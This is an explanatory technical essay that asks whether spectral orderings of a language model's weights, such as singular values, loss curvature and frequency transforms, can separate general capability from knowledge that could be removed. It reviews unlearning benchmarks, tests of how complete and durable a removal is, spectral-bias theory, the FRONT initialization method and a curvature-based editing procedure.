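# Can the spectrum of a neural network's weights separate general capability from removable knowledge?

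## What it would mean to separate capability from knowledge in the weights

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Everything it retains from training is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while people use it. The same numbers encode grammar, arithmetic, the capital of France and long passages from popular novels, along with some knowledge that could help someone engineer a virus or break into a power company's computers.

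Developers would like to remove hazardous knowledge from their models. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, and people can reach it with adversarial prompts (jailbreaks) or, if they hold the weights, by training the refusals away. Filtering the knowledge out of the training text means paying for a new training run. These drawbacks make editing a finished model appealing. A model that lacks hazardous knowledge cannot supply it even when a jailbreak succeeds, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark*.

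To delete dangerous biology or hacking knowledge from a finished model and keep the rest, a developer would need to know which parts of the weights hold that knowledge, but the weights aren't labeled. One family of proposals gets around this by breaking the weights into components, ranking them by some measure of strength, and looking for general competence at one end of the ranking and dispensable knowledge at the other. Besides safety, another motive is performance. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, quotes the researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that models might work better with less memory, and that researchers should strip out knowledge and keep a "cognitive core".

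### Weights, activations and gradients

A network processes text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The vector that arrives at a layer is called that layer's activation. The layer multiplies the activation by a weight matrix W and passes the result on, usually through a simple nonlinear function. Transformers, the standard design for language models, have two main groups of weight matrices. Attention matrices move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) matrices work on each position separately.

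Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts its training text. The gradient of the loss is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and the training algorithm uses it to make a small change to the weights that lowers the loss. For a single weight matrix, the gradient is a sum over tokens of g·aᵀ, where a is the activation entering the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) bases its unlearning method on this form. Each term is a rank-one matrix, which responds to one direction in the input and writes to one direction in the output. A trained matrix is the sum of its random starting values and many such contributions, which gives some reason to hope that it can be separated into meaningful parts.

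Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse certain requests or to make it unlearn knowledge, and attackers use it to undo both.

### Four things called a spectrum

A spectrum is an ordered list of strengths. In this literature the word refers to at least four different lists.

The most common is the list of singular values of a weight matrix. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

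W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

The vᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the uᵢ. Each piece measures how much of vᵢ is present in the incoming activation, multiplies that amount by σᵢ, and sends the result out along uᵢ. Low-rank truncation keeps the pieces with the largest σᵢ and discards the others. Among all matrices of the same rank, the truncated one is closest to the original in the sum of squared differences between entries. But Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* that this measure ignores how the network uses the matrix, so truncation can discard small weights that matter because their inputs are very active.

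A two-piece matrix makes the point. Take

W = 10·u₁v₁ᵀ + 1·u₂v₂ᵀ.

The matrix's squared norm, the sum of its squared entries, is 10² + 1² = 101. Dropping the second piece removes 1/101 of that, about 1%, so the approximation is excellent by the usual measure. An input along v₁ still produces 10u₁, but an input along v₂ now produces zero instead of u₂. Removing a piece that is small in the spectrum can therefore eliminate the only signal that a later part of the network depended on.

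The same thing happens in real models. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) divided the singular values of matrices in Pythia, a small open language model, into tenths and zeroed one tenth at a time. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage, as expected, but in two of the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth hurt prediction more than removing tenths from the middle.

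A different list comes from the curvature of the loss: how fast its slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. Where curvature is high, a small push on the weights raises the loss a lot; where it is near zero, the same push does almost nothing on average. The two-piece example shows how far this can depart from the singular values. Suppose activations typically have size 1 along v₁ and size 20 along v₂, and suppose the loss is half the average squared error of the layer's output. The curvature in the direction u₁v₁ᵀ is then the average squared activation along v₁, which is 1. For u₂v₂ᵀ it is 20², or 400. The singular values rank the first piece ahead by ten to one, and the curvature ranks the second ahead by four hundred to one. Neither calculation is wrong. The singular values describe the matrix alone, while the curvature also depends on what data flows through it. (In a deep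 network it depends on the gradients at the matrix's output too, and an approximation called K-FAC estimates it from activations and gradients together.)

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) compared ordering directions by curvature with ordering them by singular value, using the same matrices of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. At one late MLP layer, the top tenth of curvature directions responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text than to memorized text, while the bottom half responded 23% more strongly to memorized text, with a steady shift between them. The singular directions showed no such steady shift. At the last layer, the strongest tenth responded more to memorized text, so truncating the matrix would keep the directions that one would want to remove.

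"Spectral" can also describe the function that the network computes, rather than its weight matrices. A function can be written as a sum of waves, and its spectrum is the list of their strengths. For example, f(x) = sin x + 0.1·sin 50x has a strong slow wave and a weak fast one. Work on spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit slow waves before fast ones, is about this spectrum, which describes how the output varies with the input. A fast wave in f need not correspond to one piece of one weight matrix, so an editor can't tell from the function's frequencies which weights to change.

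Finally, one can treat the array of weights as a picture and take its frequency transform. This has a natural meaning in image networks, where neighboring weights in a convolution kernel, a small grid that slides across an image, multiply neighboring pixels. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) applies a Fourier transform to these kernels. The rows and columns of a typical language-model matrix have no such order. If you renumber the hidden units of an MLP and adjust the next matrix to match, the network computes exactly the same function, with the same singular values and curvature, but its frequency coefficients change completely. For example, the row (1, 1, −1, −1) is a slow wave, but the same weights reordered as (1, −1, 1, −1) are a fast one. Dubovik and colleagues sort rows and columns by size before taking a cosine transform, which makes the array smooth enough for the transform to compress.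 This is sensible for compression, but the smoothness comes partly from the sorting.

These four orderings may differ, so evidence about one does not apply to another without an argument. Even the term "singular values" is ambiguous unless the matrix is specified. Researchers decompose the weights, the change in weights after fine-tuning, or, in *RepSelect*, the gradient computed on the text to be forgotten.

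### What kind of knowledge

"Knowledge" also needs to be defined carefully. Verbatim passages are one extreme. Goodfire notes that Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book when given its opening words. Verbatim memorization is easy to score. Merullo and colleagues give the model 64 tokens of a training document and check whether it reproduces the next 48 exactly.

A single fact is less sharply defined than a string of text. "Paris is the capital of France" is specific, but the model can express it in many wordings and in answer to many questions, so no single string contains it. Knowledge of a whole domain, such as virology, is even less sharply defined, because it includes many facts, methods and associations that depend on one another and on neighboring sciences.

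Skills, unlike facts, are procedures that apply to material the model has not met before, such as drawing a logical inference or tracing what a piece of code does. A model can have the relevant facts without having the skill. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that GPT-3 could correctly complete a statement of the order of operations in arithmetic and then continue "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. The boundary between skills and facts is not sharp. A network could do much of arithmetic, which looks like a skill, by recalling stored sums, and Merullo and colleagues place arithmetic nearer to recitation than to logical reasoning, based on which weight directions it uses.

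The term "hazardous knowledge" usually refers to a mix of domain knowledge and skill. The standard test is the WMDP benchmark (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which consists of 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Because publishing real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, the experts who wrote the questions chose material more advanced than textbook facts, such as "ransomware is a type of malware", but short of actual recipes. The questions cover topics like the laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses. Some of the cybersecurity questions require reasoning about assembly code or network data, which depends little on recall. Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may lack the reasoning needed to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps.

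Researchers usually check what an edit has preserved with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Random guessing would score about 25%. MMLU measures a mix of academic knowledge and problem solving, though it is often used as a proxy for "general capability". An edit that removed facts but left reasoning intact would therefore still lower the score, and it would be impossible to tell from the average alone whether knowledge or reasoning had been damaged.

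Because the targets vary so much, it helps to distinguish two kinds of edit that people often confuse. De-memorization degrades memorized items in bulk, without anyone choosing which ones. The curvature edit of Merullo and colleagues is an example. It needs no list of passages to forget, although they used some known memorized text to decide which layers to edit and how strongly. In unlearning, the developer supplies a forget set, which is text that represents the knowledge to remove, and normally a retain set, which is text on which the model's behavior should stay the same. The breadth of de-memorization helps a publisher worried about recitation of books, because the edit also reaches passages nobody thought to list. A biosecurity team needs a more selective edit, because it wants to remove one body of knowledge, most of which the model never memorized word for word, without losing facts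 such as composers' birthdays.

### Three tests for a removal

An edit is selective if it removes the chosen knowledge and spares related knowledge. The usual evidence is a drop on WMDP with a steady MMLU average, but this can mislead. RMU, an unlearning method from Li and colleagues, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text while holding them steady on ordinary text. On the open model Zephyr-7B, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while MMLU slipped only from 58.1% to 57.1%. MMLU scores held up in college biology and college computer science but fell steeply in virology and computer security. The average barely moved because those two subjects are a small share of MMLU's 57. Selectivity is therefore better judged by scores on subjects close to the target, which may matter most to a hospital or a network defender.

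Removal is complete when the knowledge is gone from the weights, not only from the model's answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) define this precisely in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. Their definition uses a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure, removal is complete when the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero. This means that, apart from the randomness of training, the edited weights would be the same if the answer had been the other year.

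Nobody can compute that quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. They unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Learning the date of one event doesn't help a model predict the date of another, so any accuracy that returns on the held-out fifth must come from knowledge still in the weights. As a control, they retrained a model on invented birthdays it had never seen, and it reached 31.2% on the held-out ones, not far above guessing. When the facts came from the original training and the unlearning left other abilities mostly intact, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy for every method they tried, including RMU. Li and colleagues had reported that simple classifiers trained on RMU's activations could not recover the answers. These results can both be true, because activations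 show what the edited network computes on a given input, not everything its weights still store.

A failed attack does not prove that the knowledge was removed, because if an edit hid each fact in a separate way, retraining on some might not expose the others. The attack also needs facts that are independent of one another, and skills do not divide like that. Deeb and Roger say it would be hard to build such a test for coding ability, for example, and they had to filter skill-based questions out of WMDP before using it. There is no comparably clean test of whether an edit has completely removed the part of hazardous knowledge that is skill.

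Newer methods can also fail on completeness. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an edit that cut the success rate of open-ended hazardous requests to the model Qwen3.5-4B by 91.4%, but accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. The paper interprets this as evidence that the edit mainly steers the model toward refusing and does not erase the facts.

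Durability means that the knowledge stays gone after further training. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and another unlearning method and found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the original performance. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still lists recovery through relearning among the main weaknesses of work on dangerous knowledge. Sondej and colleagues set nearly the same three requirements for their method, which must remove the target, preserve general ability, and resist relearning.

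Durability and completeness overlap but are not the same. If the information is absent, training on unrelated text cannot bring it back, but training on the removed material always can, since any capable model can learn virology from virology papers. A claim of durability therefore has to specify the attack, including what data the attacker has and how long they train, and ideally it compares the edited model with one that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that studies of relearning speed usually lack that comparison, so nobody can tell whether the edited model recovers the knowledge faster than a model would learn it for the first time. A relearning test is also useful only if the edit removed something. The relearning trial on Qwen3.5-4B ran for 100 training steps, but the edit had lowered the multiple-choice score by little more than one percentage point, so there was almost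 nothing to recover.

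## Frequency: the order in which functions are learned, and frequency transforms of the weights

The idea that general capability and removable knowledge might separate by frequency comes from spectral bias, also called the frequency principle, which is the tendency of networks to fit the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts. If a network learns broad patterns first and fine detail later, the detail might sit in its own part of the weights, where an editor could filter it out. There is good evidence for this learning order, but much less evidence that the weights separate in this way.

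### Learning a sum of waves

The standard demonstration comes from Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. Their target was a sum of ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1,

y(z) = A₁ sin(2π·5z + φ₁) + A₂ sin(2π·10z + φ₂) + … + A₁₀ sin(2π·50z + φ₁₀),

with random phases φ. A network with six layers of 256 units trained on 200 evenly spaced points of this curve. At intervals during training, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output and divided its strength at each of the ten frequencies by the strength in the target. A ratio of 1 means that the network has fitted that wave.

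The ratios reached 1 in order of frequency, slowest first. The network still fitted the slow waves first when the researchers repeated the experiment with amplitudes that rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The slow waves contributed very little to the error in this second experiment, so the network was not simply reducing its largest errors first.

Networks can take much longer to learn high frequencies than low ones. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the sum of two waves, with frequencies 4 and 14. The network fitted the lower-frequency wave after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and the whole function after about 22,000.

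Both groups also ran experiments closer to memorization. Basri and colleagues trained an image network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after randomly changing half of the labels. Accuracy on clean test images rose sharply at first, then fell as the network memorized the wrong labels. Rahaman and colleagues took two classes of MNIST digits and added a wave to the target values as noise. The network learned a slow wave early and did worse on clean held-out images. With a fast wave, it learned the true labels first, and the error on held-out images dipped before the network began to fit the noise.

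A network can learn the general rule and the exceptions at different times, so a developer who stops training at the right moment gets mostly the rule. Someone editing a finished model can't use this difference in timing, because by then the same weights produce both.

### Why fast waves take longer

The explanation is cleanest for a very wide network, whose weights barely move during training. Its output then changes almost linearly with its weights, and one can work out how the error shrinks. Let e be the list of errors on the n training points. One step of gradient descent with step size η turns e into

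(I − ηH)e,

where H is an n × n matrix. Its entry in row i and column j measures how far a correction at point j also moves the output at point i.

An eigenvector of H is a pattern of errors that H rescales without changing its shape, and the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. If the error starts as one of these patterns, after t steps it is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its original size. Any other error is a sum of these patterns, and each decays independently at its own rate.

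If the training points lie evenly around a circle, H depends only on the angles between them, and its eigenvectors are ordinary sine and cosine waves. Basri and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for a two-layer network. For even frequencies k they are

λₖ = 2(k² + 1) / (π²(k² − 1)²),

which falls roughly as 1/k² once k is large. The time needed to learn a wave should therefore grow as the square of its frequency. Suppose, for example, that λ falls exactly as 1/k² and that each step removes 10% of the error at k = 1. The same step removes only 0.4% of the error at k = 5. The slow wave's error falls below a tenth of its starting size after 22 steps, and the fast wave's takes 575.

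Measured training times followed this law fairly well, even outside the setting of the theory. Basri and colleagues recorded how long four kinds of network took to reach a 5% error at each frequency k. The time grew as k raised to a power between 1.94 and 2.15, including for networks with five and ten hidden layers. The two-wave demonstration fits the law less well. Under the law, going from frequency 4 to 14 should multiply the time by about 12, but the reported epochs differ by a factor of about 440. Basri and colleagues also leave open whether theory built on nearly fixed weights applies to large practical systems.

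### Exceptions to the order

A low frequency does not by itself make a wave easy to learn. The original two-layer theory left out biases, the constants that a network adds to each unit's input. Basri and colleagues proved that without biases the network cannot represent odd frequencies of 3 or higher. It can learn cos 4θ but not cos 3θ, even though cos 3θ has a lower frequency. When trained on cos 3θ, it fits the training points by combining even frequencies but behaves erratically between them. Adding biases lets the network represent these odd frequencies.

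The order can also reverse. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint I*, studied an idealized relative of the two-layer network whose output is a blend of bell-shaped bumps of width h placed around a circle. Training moves the bumps. Moving a bump changes the output in proportion to the bump's slope, which favors fast variation, while the bump's smoothness suppresses it. The eigenvalue for frequency k reflects both effects:

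λₖ ∝ h²k² · exp(−h²k²/2).

The eigenvalue rises with frequency k up to k = √2/h and falls beyond that. With wide bumps (h = 1), it peaks at about k = 1.4. For a target with waves at k = 1 and k = 3, the faster wave has about a sixth of the slower one's eigenvalue, and the slower wave converged first in the simulation, as usual. With narrow bumps (h = 0.2), the peak moves to about k = 7. For a target with waves at k = 1 and k = 5, the faster wave has about fifteen times the slower one's eigenvalue, and the faster wave converged first in the simulation.

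Some bias toward low frequencies seems widespread. In *How Much does Initialization Affect Generalization?*, Ramasinghe, Mac Donald and colleagues prove that a weak form of it holds for any model whose output varies smoothly with its parameters, when training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. They also argue that gradient descent from a bad starting point can itself cause poor generalization. The learning order depends on the model's design and initial weights as well as on the target, so learning low frequencies first is a strong tendency with known exceptions.

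### From waves in the output to directions in the weights

In the idealized linear setting, each wave v in the output corresponds to a direction in the weights. The outputs on the training points can be written as Zᵀw, where w lists all the weights and Z holds the sensitivity of each output to each weight. Then H = ZᵀZ, and the curvature of the squared error in weight space is ZZᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues. The direction corresponding to v is Zv. Where slow waves have larger eigenvalues than fast waves, the slow waves correspond to high-curvature directions and the fast waves to nearly flat ones. This fits with the finding of Merullo and colleagues that low-curvature directions respond more strongly to memorized text.

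This is of limited help to an editor, because the direction Zv generally involves weights across the whole hidden layer and can't be found by picking out one matrix entry or one coefficient of a frequency transform. The correspondence also depends on the linear approximation, and trained deep networks can depart from that. In the linear model, adding random noise to the weights disturbs each wave with a variance proportional to its eigenvalue, so slow waves should be disturbed most. But when Rahaman and colleagues perturbed the weights of their trained six-layer network, averaging over 100 random directions, they found that the fast waves were much more fragile. They conclude that expressing fast waves requires finely tuned weights that work together.

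A more basic problem is how to define the frequency of a fact. Frequency here describes how quickly the output changes as the input changes, so it depends on which inputs are close to each other. This is obvious for points on a circle, but for sentences it depends on how the model represents them, and that representation changes during training. Even for simple data, Rahaman and colleagues found that fast variation becomes easier to learn when the inputs lie on an intricately shaped surface. For example, a label that alternates rapidly along a winding curve can vary slowly across the space around it.

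A mislabeled digit is high-frequency because nearly identical images carry a different label. Hazardous knowledge usually varies more smoothly. The correct answer to a question about growing a virus stays the same across dozens of phrasings, and questions about related viruses tend to have related answers. Some ordinary skills require abrupt changes. Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its meaning, and whole numbers alternate between even and odd. A filter that smoothed a model's responses could well damage its handling of negation before it affected its knowledge of virology. Verbatim recitation may fit the high-frequency description better, but experiments on sine waves and digits can't show whether it does.

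### Transforming the weights directly

Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *One-for-All Model Initialization with Frequency-Domain Knowledge*, apply a frequency transform to the weights themselves rather than to the function the network computes. Their method, FRONT, uses a single pretrained model to initialize new models of various sizes. They argue that the low-frequency part of the weights holds basic knowledge that is independent of any task, while the high-frequency part holds task-specific details. If that were true, it would be close to the separation needed to remove specific knowledge while keeping general capability.

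FRONT uses the discrete cosine transform, which also underlies JPEG compression. For a list of M numbers x[0], …, x[M − 1], the coefficient at frequency k is

X[k] = α(k) · Σₙ x[n] cos(π(2n + 1)k / 2M),

where α(k) is a scaling constant. X[0] is proportional to the average of the list, X[1] measures a slow drift from one end to the other, and the last coefficient measures rapid alternation.

A transformer has the same kinds of weight matrix in every layer, so Shen and colleagues stack all the matrices of one kind into a three-dimensional block, indexed by layer, input and output. They apply the cosine transform along all three axes. A mask then keeps a coefficient only if its frequency is within the lowest fraction r along every axis (the lowest half when r = 0.5), and sets the others to zero. To build a larger network, they pad the block of kept coefficients with zeros up to the new size.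 To build a smaller one, they trim the block further. The inverse transform then turns the coefficients back into weights without any training.

Their first piece of evidence comes from fine-tuning a pretrained DeiT, an image-recognition transformer, on five tasks. They tracked the cosine similarity (which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction) between its coefficients and their original values. The low-frequency coefficients stayed close to their starting values throughout, and the high-frequency ones changed much more.

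This is weaker evidence than it looks, because cosine similarity depends on how large a change is relative to the original coefficients. Adding a perpendicular change of length 1 to a group of coefficients with total length 10 gives a similarity of 0.995 to the original, but adding it to a group of length 1 gives 0.71. If pretrained weights have most of their strength at low frequencies, the low-frequency part would look stable even if fine-tuning changed both parts by the same amount. Even a real difference would only show where fine-tuning stores new information, which may not be where pretraining stored old facts.

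The transfer results are stronger. Shen and colleagues used FRONT to start a 6-layer DeiT from a 12-layer one already trained on the image collection ImageNet, then trained the smaller model for 10 epochs. It reached 63.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 40.6% from a random start and 57.7% after 150 epochs of ordinary training. With 12 layers, however, 150 epochs of ordinary training reached 68.6%, while 10 epochs with FRONT reached 65.3%.

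In language, a small BERT, an older text model, was started from a BERT with twice its depth and width. After pretraining and fine-tuning, it averaged 64.63 on GLUE, a set of English sentence-understanding tasks, compared with 53.31 for the same small model from a random start. The gains ranged from 2 points on detecting paraphrases to 37 on rating how similar two sentences are. Transfer also worked between different designs. Starting a small GPT from BERT's low frequencies saved 27% of the computation needed to reach a target loss, and transfer from GPT to BERT saved 15%.

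The most direct comparison between frequencies came from moving weights from a wider DeiT to a narrower one. Shen and colleagues initialized the narrower model from a low, middle or high band of the wider model's coefficients, with all bands the same size. After 10 epochs, the 6-layer models reached 53.7%, 34.6% and 36.0% respectively, compared with 40.6% from a random start. Low frequencies clearly make a better starting point, but this doesn't show that high frequencies hold dispensable knowledge, because a band that is useless to a new network can still matter a great deal in the original one.

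Another of their experiments casts doubt on a clean split. They varied r, the share of the spectrum that the new model inherits. When the source was an ordinary trained model, ImageNet accuracy rose with r, from 60.63% at r = 0.33 to 64.79% at r = 0.67 and 66.19% at r = 1.00. This suggests that the high frequencies held some useful information.

The pattern changed when they first trained the source model further with a penalty on high-frequency coefficients. At each penalty setting, accuracy then varied by less than one percentage point across all values of r, and the best result was 68.02%, at r = 0.67. The penalty pushes useful structure into the low frequencies, so discarding the rest loses little. The extra training created this separation, since useful structure extended across the spectrum in the original model.

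### Renumbering the neurons

There is also a problem with the weight spectrum itself, which depends on how an MLP's hidden units happen to be numbered. The network's function does not. If the MLP computes W₂·s(W₁x), where s is a simple function applied to each hidden unit separately, and P is a matrix that shuffles the hidden units, then

(W₂Pᵀ)·s(PW₁x) = W₂·s(W₁x)

for every input x, because s treats every unit alike.

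A four-weight example shows how renumbering hidden units affects a frequency filter. Suppose a layer's four hidden units have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 from some input, and renumbering the units puts these weights in the order 4, 1, 3, 2. The table gives the share of the squared variation around the average at each frequency, and the weights that remain after a filter keeps only the average and the slowest wave.

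| Order of the weights | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Weights after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 99.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 3.96, 3.10, 1.90, 1.04 |
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 68.3% | 3.00, 2.71, 2.29, 2.00 |

In the first order, the filter barely changes the weights. In the second, the unit whose weight was 1 ends up with 2.71. The two networks computed the same function before filtering and now differ considerably only because their units were numbered differently.

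The objection is weaker for FRONT's depth axis than for its width axes. Layers run in a fixed sequence, so smoothness from one layer to the next can mean something, whereas the width axes have no natural order. FRONT's results are consistent with this: a transfer that changed only the depth reached 63.3%, and one that changed only the width reached 56.9%, although the source models were comparably good. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to disrupted "dimensional structure". Some of what FRONT transfers, such as the average along an axis (the k = 0 coefficient), would survive any renumbering and may account for part of the benefit. Shuffling the source model's hidden units before the transform and repeating the experiment would test this, but Shen and colleagues report no such control and do not discuss renumbering.

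They come closest to replying in their appendix, where they defend the cosine transform against alternatives. They argue that low frequency always means smoothness because the cosine waves are fixed in advance. But because the waves are fixed, renumbering a layer's units changes the frequencies in its weights. The SVD avoids this problem because it derives its directions from the matrix, so their entries are reordered along with the units. (In the same appendix, a version of FRONT based on the SVD did worse, at 53.0% against 63.3%, though the task was to resize a network, which the cosine transform makes easy.) They also hypothesize that these smooth patterns in the weights encode general, task-independent knowledge. The shuffled layer is a counterexample to this as a general rule, since the same knowledge can be stored in both smooth and jagged weights. The hypothesis might still hold on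 average for networks whose units are in the order that training leaves them.

Researchers disagree about which end of the weight spectrum is the general one. FRONT treats the low frequencies as general, but *FREE-Merging* (2025), which describes a method for combining several fine-tuned models into one, puts task-specific information there. It reports retaining task expertise by rescaling these low-frequency signals, using only 1% of the parameters. The two methods serve different purposes and the conflict may have an explanation, but they imply opposite choices about which frequencies to remove when deleting specialized knowledge.

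### Transfer is not deletion

FRONT's experiments measure how quickly a new model learns from inherited weights. Its ImageNet scores come after 10 epochs of further training, which could restore much of what the filter had removed. For language, Shen and colleagues report that the small BERT began pretraining with a much lower loss than a randomly initialized one, so some competence survived the transform. But they did not test whether filtering the weights removed a chosen set of facts while leaving others intact. FRONT therefore doesn't show whether filtering can remove knowledge selectively or whether the removal would last.

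Nobody seems to have published that test for frequency coefficients. Work that deletes knowledge by decomposing weights tends to use other decompositions, such as the SVD in *SEMU* (2025). A first experiment would take fairly little compute. One could remove the high-frequency coefficients from a pretrained language model's weights and measure verbatim recitation, factual recall and reasoning before any retraining. One could then shuffle the hidden units of the original model and repeat the test. If the two filtered copies lost different knowledge, then what the filter removes would depend on how the units are numbered.

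## Theory: why shared structure and single examples occupy different directions

Ordering weights by curvature, like ordering them by singular value, doesn't depend on how the neurons are numbered, whereas a frequency transform does. Curvature also depends on the data as well as the weights, so it can reflect whether a direction matters for many inputs or only a few.

### Fisher information and K-FAC

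The usual measure of curvature in this work is the Fisher information. Suppose a network gives probability p(y | x) to output y for input x, and let s be the gradient of log p(y | x), which lists how fast that log-probability changes with each weight. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, define the Fisher information matrix as

F = E[s sᵀ].

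The average E is over inputs from the training data and outputs sampled from the network's own predictions. If the weights change by a small δ, ½δᵀFδ approximates how far the output probabilities move. Moving the weights slightly along an eigenvector of F with a large eigenvalue changes the outputs a lot. For the standard language-model loss, F also equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, a common approximation to the curvature of the loss.

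F is far too big to compute for a large model. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 40 million weights, so its block of F has 1.6 quadrillion entries. K-FAC gets around this by using the form of the gradient, which for one token is g·aᵀ, with a the incoming activation and g the gradient at the output. The block of F for this matrix is then

F = E[ggᵀ ⊗ aaᵀ] ≈ E[ggᵀ] ⊗ E[aaᵀ] = G ⊗ A,

where ⊗ (the Kronecker product) multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. (Martens and Grosse write A ⊗ G, because they list the weights column by column.) G and A together have only 116 million entries. If G has eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and A has eigenvectors vⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ, then each pair gives one direction in the weights, the rank-one matrix uᵢvⱼᵀ, with curvature λᵢμⱼ.

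K-FAC replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, which discards any relation between activations and gradients. Suppose half of all tokens have a = (1, 0) and g = (1, 0), and the other half have a = (0, 1) and g = (0, 1). The true curvature is ½ for each of the two pairings that occur and zero for the two that don't, but K-FAC gives all four a curvature of ¼. A memorized item with an unusual pairing of a common activation and a common gradient could therefore look like shared structure.

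Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and say it captures the "coarse structure" of F. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that activations and gradients are not independent in practice and describes a refinement, EK-FAC, that corrects for this. According to *LSVD* (2026), the error can also differ between layers, which makes comparisons of curvature across layers less reliable than comparisons within one matrix.

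### Averaging over examples

When a network has memorized an example, its loss on that example is often very sensitive to small weight changes. Merullo and colleagues cite several studies that find this sharpness, but their own work locates memorization in the flat directions. Both findings can be true because the cited studies measure curvature one example at a time, while the Fisher information averages over many examples.

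Suppose 10,000 training examples all use one shared direction in the weights, and each has a curvature of 1 along it. Each example also has a private direction, perpendicular to all the others, along which its own curvature is 100. The average curvature is 1 along the shared direction but only 100/10,000, or 0.01, along each private direction, because the other 9,999 examples contribute nothing there. Each private direction is therefore 100 times flatter than the shared one in the average, even though it is 100 times sharper for its own example.

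Averaging dilutes the private directions, because an example's contribution to the Fisher information is never negative. This is more accurate than Merullo and colleagues' description of the directions as largely canceling, and the difference matters for text that appears many times. If 100 of the 10,000 examples were copies of one passage, the average curvature along its private direction would be 100 × 100/10,000 = 1, the same as for the shared direction. By this argument, a famous speech widely quoted online should be harder to remove by cutting flat directions than a passage that appears once.

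The argument also gives no way to tell memorized facts from rarely used skills. A general skill needed for one input in 10,000 is diluted just as much as a memorized phone number. Rarity also depends on the sample used to compute F, so if that sample consisted of virology papers, directions used for virology would move toward the top of the ordering.

Confidence can also make a direction look flat. For a network that chooses between two outputs using a weighted sum of its inputs x, a single example contributes p(1 − p)·xxᵀ to F, where p is the probability of one output. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two outputs are equally likely, but 0.0099 when one has a probability of 99%. A passage that a model reproduces with near certainty may therefore contribute little curvature, even along its own direction.

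One can check the averaging argument directly by asking how many examples contribute to each direction. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, do this with a participation ratio,

(Σᵢ cᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ cᵢ²),

where cᵢ is the curvature that example i contributes along the direction and n is the number of examples. The ratio is 1 if all examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one does. In the first layer of an image classifier, ordinary photographs dominated the high-curvature directions and memorized images of pure noise dominated the low ones, as the argument predicts. But when the network had instead memorized wrong labels on real photographs, the mislabeled and correctly labeled photographs contributed in a constant proportion across the whole spectrum. A mislabeled photograph still looks like other photographs,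 so it probably shares many directions with them.

### The curvature edit, step by step

Merullo and colleagues turn the averaging argument into an edit of a weight matrix W:

1. Run a sample of text through the model and compute A from the activations entering W and G from the gradients at its output.
2. Find the eigenvectors of G and A, and put them in the columns of two matrices, U_G and U_A.
3. Compute C = U_GᵀWU_A. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the amount of the direction uᵢvⱼᵀ that W contains.
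4. Give each pair (i, j) the curvature mass λᵢμⱼ, and sort the pairs from largest to smallest.
5. Keep pairs from the top until their combined mass reaches a chosen fraction ρ of the total. Set every other entry of C to zero.
6. Rebuild the matrix as U_G C U_Aᵀ.

For example, if λ = (10, 1) and μ = (5, 1), the four masses are 50, 10, 5 and 1, which sum to 66. With ρ = 0.6, the edit must keep a mass of at least 39.6, so it keeps only the first pair. With ρ = 0.9, it must keep at least 59.4, so it keeps the first two pairs.

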